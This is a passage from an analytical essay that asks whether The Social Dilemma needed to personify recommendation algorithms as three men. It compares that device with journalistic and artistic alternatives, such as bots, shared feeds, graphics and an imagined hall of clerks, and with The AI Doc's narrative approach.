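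Some harms have little to do with ranking, so a control room wouldn't explain them, and Owen's remedy of changing a weight in a ranking score wouldn't fix them either. Robertson's *Telling people to delete Facebook won't fix the internet* calls the film "clever but simplistic". In a passage that Newton quotes, she notes that false rumours contributed to lynchings in India after spreading on WhatsApp, a private messaging service with no algorithm choosing what people read. She adds that several far-right killers had been active on small forums such as 8chan and Gab, which weren't driven mainly by algorithms or profit.

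Newton contrasted the film with a memo by Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook had fired in August 2020. Zhang had spent three years removing fake accounts and had found governments, including those of Azerbaijan and Honduras, using them against their own citizens. Facebook mostly didn't dispute her findings, but said that its civic integrity team, a separate group that deals with threats such as foreign influence on elections, had more pressing problems in other countries. The cause was a decision about which countries' problems to deal with first, and the remedy would have been more staff or different priorities. Newton took Zhang more seriously than he took the film-makers because she "showed her work", naming the countries and describing what she had found, so that Facebook had to answer specific claims.

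## The argument that the harm needed a face

Sophie Zhang's memo was more precise than *The Social Dilemma*, but she wrote it for colleagues, and it had no story to hold a stranger's attention. Someone defending the film's three men can start from that difference. The defence doesn't have to claim that a feed resembles three men, only that a mass audience would not have grasped the harm without them. It has four premises:

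1. The process that does the harm is invisible.
2. Interviews alone would not have held a mass audience.
3. A character makes the process possible to follow.
4. No more accurate device would have done as well.

Most of the disagreement is about the last claim, that no more accurate device would have worked as well. If one would have, the film-makers could have avoided the inaccuracies, even if feeds are invisible, interviews are dull and characters help.

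### Filming what happens behind the screen

Jeff Orlowski, who wanted to show the other side of the screen, told Science & Film that he had faced a similar problem in his climate documentaries, which were also about changes people can't easily see. Vickie Curtis thought the size of the subject made the problem harder. "You can't point your camera at all of humanity," she said in TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Director on the ‘Underlying Question’ That Drove the Film*.

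A crew can't film a ranking score as it could a remote, slowly melting glacier, and a shot of a server would explain nothing. It can film the results of the ranking, which are on billions of phones, but users can't see anyone else's feed, so they have little idea how their own differs. Because so much of the process is invisible, film-makers need some way to show it at work, but they don't have to invent people to do so.

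Curtis's other reason was that the film "has a lot of talking heads". She told Connecticut College that the team wrestled for a long time with how to make it more cinematic. According to TheWrap, Orlowski said that they had so much talk they could easily have filled six to eight hours, and they considered making a series.

The screenwriter Craig Detweiler, who published his own book about technology companies in 2013, agreed that a film could do what books had not. In AI and Faith's *A Screenwriter and a Computer Scientist Critique The Social Dilemma*, he said many people had given similar warnings, but a 90-minute film connected far better with fears viewers already had. He credited much of this to the interviews, saying that criticism of an app becomes a confession when it comes from a programmer who regrets his own work rather than from a reporter. He also thought the film suited an election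 year in which people were already worried about manipulation.

So the interviews may have held viewers better than Curtis feared. In any case, without the three men, the film would still have had Ben and his family, and viewers could have followed the family's story without seeing inside a control room.

### What the men help viewers to follow

The best evidence that the three men are effective comes from viewers who remembered them. The writer who interviewed Orlowski for Filmmaker called them an unexpectedly powerful choice and reported picturing "a desperate Trekkie whining for attention" when hearing notification pings.

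This writer had learned the true and useful lesson that a notification is often an attempt to bring someone back rather than a piece of news. The image of a whining fan also makes the software much less frightening than the film's calculating men do. But it covers only notifications, the simplest thing the men do. It leaves out predictions, comparisons with similar users and weights, and a cartoon of a begging phone could have taught the same lesson.

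Science & Film's interviewer had a milder reaction. The day after seeing the film, she was second-guessing her habits and wondering what was behind them. When Orlowski asked whether her phone felt different, she said the film had made her uncomfortable but hadn't necessarily changed what she did. She pointed out that the experts in the film understood the technology far better than any user and still struggled with their own habits. Orlowski was content with this. He hoped viewers would look at their phones and ask why they were seeing a notification.

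Gilad Berenstein, a technology entrepreneur who already knew about social algorithms, found the personification disturbing because it put a "sinister and deliberative face" on an opaque operation. He thought the film could have explained Facebook's business model more straightforwardly, for example by asking what would change if users paid a subscription. Detweiler said in the same interview that many viewers contacted him to say "See? I knew it," which shows that the film confirmed their suspicions but not that it taught them how a feed works.

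These reactions support the claim that the men are vivid and make people curious, but they are weak evidence that viewers could follow the process afterwards.

### Who watched, and what changed

In a letter to shareholders, Netflix (2020) reported that 38 million member households had chosen to watch *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days. The company's two most watched documentary features up to then were this film and the true-crime film *American Murder: The Family Next Door*, which was on track to reach 52 million. *American Murder* drew its larger audience without a personified algorithm, though it told the story of a real crime.

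A household had "chosen" a film if someone watched two minutes of it, so those who switched off before the three men appeared still counted. Netflix had previously required 70% of a film, which for *The Social Dilemma* would be about 66 minutes. The company said the looser measure gave figures about 35% higher on average, according to Next TV's *Netflix Cuts Definition of a ‘View’ Down to 2 Minutes*. If that average held for this film, about 28 million households watched most of it:

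38 million / 1.35 ≈ 28 million

Netflix wanted to impress investors, and The Playlist's *Netflix Releases Yet More Crazy Numbers Touting The Success Of ‘Enola Holmes’* warned that outsiders could not verify the company's figures and that it had obviously picked the flattering ones. Hours watched would better show whether people kept watching. A year later, according to Fortune (2021), co-chief executive Ted Sarandos presented hours for Netflix's biggest hits, along with the number of accounts that had watched at least two minutes. The costume drama *Bridgerton* led that second measure with 82 million accounts.

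Tristan Harris gave a larger estimate, 100 million viewers, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2021. That is possible, since it would take 2.6 people in each of the 38 million households, or fewer if many others watched later. But Harris has an interest in the film's success, and his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, still gave the audience as "100+ million" in *Awareness in Action* in 2025. A count would presumably have grown in four years, so this looks more like a round number that people kept repeating.

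Even a reliable figure would show only how many people watched the film. People can watch it without understanding feeds any better, and even a large audience that does understand them may not get a law passed. The film had been on Netflix for seven months by the April hearing, where Senator Dick Durbin asked Harris why the United States had been slow to respond when the European Union was acting boldly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Why is the U.S. Slow to Respond*.

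The film's makers had better access than most campaigners. About a year after the release, they were in talks with more than 85 policymakers around the world, and Orlowski told TheWrap that he heard a big change in tone. The Center for Humane Technology says that people often mention the film as a reason for banning social media in schools. It also says that the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 cited the film as a catalyst, but it quotes none of them. The states sued two years after Frances Haugen's leak, which gave the public internal evidence that the film did not have. The film may well have made such lawsuits more popular, but nobody has shown that they depended on it.

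### Feeds without a villain

In July 2021, ten months after Netflix released the film, *The Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of TikTok that shows how much a journalist can explain without giving the software a face. The reporters created more than 100 bots and assigned each an age, a location and some interests, but never entered the interests into the app. According to 9to5Mac, TikTok first showed each bot very popular videos that moderators had checked. When the bot found a hashtag or image related to its interests, it stopped scrolling and sometimes watched the video again. Its feed gradually narrowed from popular videos on any subject to less popular ones about those interests.

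Many feeds adapted to the bots' interests in under two hours, and some in under 40 minutes, according to the passage from the *Journal*'s video that Pocketnow quotes. The most important signal was how long a bot lingered on a video. A viewer can follow every step of this demonstration, which uses a real feed. The *Journal* had Guillaume Chaslot, one of the film's interviewees, analyse the results.

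Like the automated accounts that researchers use to audit YouTube, the bots can't show how a person would have reacted. The reporters gave one bot an interest in sadness and depression, and it would have kept stopping for sad videos long after a sad teenager got bored. Real feeds could therefore narrow less than the bots' feeds did, and TikTok challenged the method. The *Journal* also didn't entirely avoid personification, since its video was titled "How TikTok's Algorithm Figures Out Your Deepest Desires" (Price 2021, *Wall St. Journal Video Investigation*).

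The investigation's political effects are easier to trace than the film's. Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm* lists them. Senator Amy Klobuchar cited the reporting in a committee hearing. Senator John Thune said it helped make the case for a bill that would require platforms to offer an alternative to their opaque algorithms. A House subcommittee wrote to TikTok's chief executive, and eight state attorneys general began an investigation. The list is self-promotional, since it is part of an awards entry, but it names people who made public statements. A 13-minute video and interactive graphics were apparently enough to interest lawmakers, whatever the size of their audience.

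Another approach is to show people somebody else's feed, as the website TheirTube does. The designer Tomo Kihara got the idea while arguing with a man who thought climate change was a hoax and assumed that everyone saw the same things on YouTube as he did. Kihara and Polina Alexeenko interviewed people who had been in recommendation bubbles, then set up six YouTube accounts that subscribed to the channels those people followed and watched videos from them (FlowingData, 2020). Every day the site collected what YouTube recommended to each account.

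TheirTube appeared two months before *The Social Dilemma* reached Netflix, so a more accurate way to portray the algorithm already existed. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported the project, says that it went viral, that newspapers from Austria to Japan wrote about it, and that a Dutch public broadcaster adapted the code for an election. But "viral" doesn't measure how many people it reached. The site also shows the results of ranking but not how they were calculated, and its accounts watched only the channels that created the bubble. The Markup's *Split Screen* (2021) similarly compared different Americans' Facebook feeds.

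Charts can show the causes more directly. In October 2021 *The Washington Post* used leaked documents and conversations with insiders to show how different approaches to Facebook's algorithm changed which kinds of post flourished, as Nieman Lab reported. Someone using such a graphic can see that the formula matters, while viewers of the control room have to infer it. The *Post* later analysed the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, who were real people rather than bots, though they had volunteered. It found that mental health videos were "stickier" than many others, because watching one easily brought more and they were harder to get rid of afterwards, according to FlowingData.

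| Device | Known audience | What it gets right | What it distorts or omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film's control room | 38 million households in four weeks | Predictions based on similar users; competing goals | Gives the software wishes and plans |
| The *Journal*'s TikTok bots | Unknown | A real feed responding to watch time | Bots never get bored |
| TheirTube | Unknown | Real recommendations for six viewing histories | Leaves out the calculation |
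| The *Post*'s Facebook graphic | Unknown | Different formulas favour different posts | Reconstructs a formula that Facebook kept secret |

The film probably reached far more people than the others, but this doesn't show that the three men were the reason. Netflix put the film in front of its subscribers, whereas people had to find a newspaper graphic or an art project themselves. A fair test would compare it with a feature film on Netflix that used TheirTube's method. "Nosedive" was on Netflix and had no villain, but it is fiction and has little to do with ranking posts. It is therefore unclear whether something more accurate would have done as well.

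An account without a villain can still be dishonest. In January 2021, Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* explained the company's ranking system through an imaginary user called Juan. It conveys the scale well, describing trillions of posts and thousands of signals for each person. Tech Policy Press' *It's not you, Juan, it's us* objected that Facebook had left out how much it spies on Juan to rank his posts.

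A chart doesn't ensure that people will think about the formula either. Another *Post* project used readers' data to show how TikTok held people over six months. After summarising it, FlowingData's writer suggested looking at the project and then maybe deleting the app. This is the individual remedy that critics disliked in the film, though the *Post* project had no actor.

Most of these alternatives have a character of some kind. The *Journal*'s bots have ages and interests, TheirTube has six personas, and Facebook has Juan. They all stand for users, as Ben does. This suggests that the defenders are right that audiences need a person to follow, but that the person doesn't have to represent the software.

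### A hall full of clerks

The film-makers could also have kept the control room and changed who worked in it. Suppose that Kartheiser plays every clerk in an enormous hall. One clerk gets a slip with a user's number and a few hundred posts, each with some probabilities beside it. He multiplies, adds, sorts and sends back a list. This takes about a second, roughly the time Facebook says a feed needs to load. He then picks up a slip for a woman in another country, without knowing that the last one was Ben's.

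If three billion people each opened the app ten times a day, the hall would need about 350,000 clerks:

3 billion × 10 / 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 347,000 requests per second

When Ben locks his phone away, nobody panics, because nobody notices that his slips have stopped arriving. Elsewhere in the hall, a clerk prepares notifications for everyone who has been absent for three days. The highest number on Ben's sheet, 92.3%, is next to a post by someone called Ana. The clerk stamps it and moves on. The scene would still have tension, because the audience knows who Ana is and what the notification will do to Ben. Later, a clerk sends Ben to the rally in exactly the same way he once sent him "epic fails".

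The weights are posted on the wall. When a manager replaces the 30 beside "reshare" with 1.5, every list in the hall changes at once. A second notice, from another department, could contradict the first. BloombergQuint's *How Facebook Algorithms Can Fight Over Your Feed*, which drew on Facebook's internal documents, said that a tangle of conflicting algorithms can determine what users see.

This version would lose a good deal. The three men explain their work by talking to one another, but silent clerks would need a narrator, adding another voice to a film that already has too many talking heads. The jokes would go, and so would the chase, because nobody in the hall is after Ben. Detweiler thought the chills came from giving the technology a face, hands and a body, and a clerk who doesn't look up is less chilling than one who gloats. Viewers might also be less outraged, if Bigman's findings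 about algorithms and motives apply to films.

The clerks would also mislead people. Some viewers would feel sorry for the staff or think employees read their posts. The manager might become the new villain, though she would at least represent people who exist.

### How The AI Doc handled the same problem

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. According to Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, Daniel Kwan, one of its producers, had worried for years about what algorithms were doing to storytelling, and the worry became urgent after he saw *The Social Dilemma*. He calls social media "the baby AI". Davis Coombe helped edit both films, and Harris appears in both.

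The makers had an even harder subject to film. Harris called artificial intelligence a "hyper-object", the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for something so widely spread that people meet only pieces of it. His examples, in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, were a data centre on old farmland and a niece who can't find a job. Kwan contrasted this with nuclear war, which has one obvious worst case. The 1983 television film *The Day After* could show that case, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him greatly depressed. Kwan thought nobody could make one such scene for artificial intelligence, because it might affect almost everything.

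They responded by giving the film a human face without giving one to the technology. Daniel Roher, who directed the film with Charlie Tyrell, appears as a worried expectant father who learns on the audience's behalf. He hears how badly things could go and tells his wife, who sends him out to find some hope. He then meets the optimists, can't reconcile their views with the pessimists', and finally goes to the chief executives. Coombe told Boris FX's *The AI Doc* that without a narrative device they had an "academic essay" about a technical subject, which is close to Curtis's complaint about talking heads.

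The team had planned an animated film within the film about two possible futures, which would have been more like *The Social Dilemma*'s acted scenes. The other editor, Daysha Broadway, had cut storyboards together and recorded temporary voices for it, but the finished film leaves it out. It keeps Tyrell's stop-motion animation, which uses real objects. Coombe reused a model mountain from a discarded scene for Roher's climb towards the chief executives.

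Those executives partly fill the role that the three men played in the earlier film. The producers secured three of the five they wanted, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The interviews came so late that Coombe saved them for the end, where they supply some plot. But the executives are real people answering for real decisions. They don't reassure Roher, and the film doesn't make them villains. Another producer, Jonathan Wang, said the film's common thread was incentives. When a third producer, Ted Tremper, asked interviewees how a film about AI could go wrong, some told him not to make one about killer robots.

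This approach avoids most of what critics disliked about the control room, but it still involves some invention, since Coombe admitted that many of Roher's reactions come from other moments in the same interviews. It also shows a man learning about a technology more than the technology at work. As evidence that people understood it, Tremper says his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, could explain it back to him. That is encouraging, but his father is only one viewer and is related to the producer. Attendance would also be a poor test of the method because, as Kwan concedes, many people no longer watch documentaries in cinemas.

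In *The Social Dilemma*, Orlowski could have played a part like Roher's. He told Science & Film that he was "super addicted to Facebook" around the election, when he started work on the film. He deleted the app and put a news app in the same spot on his phone, so that he would open that instead. A film about him finding out why he kept opening Facebook would have had a real person as its main character, though it would have needed other scenes to show how a feed compares people.
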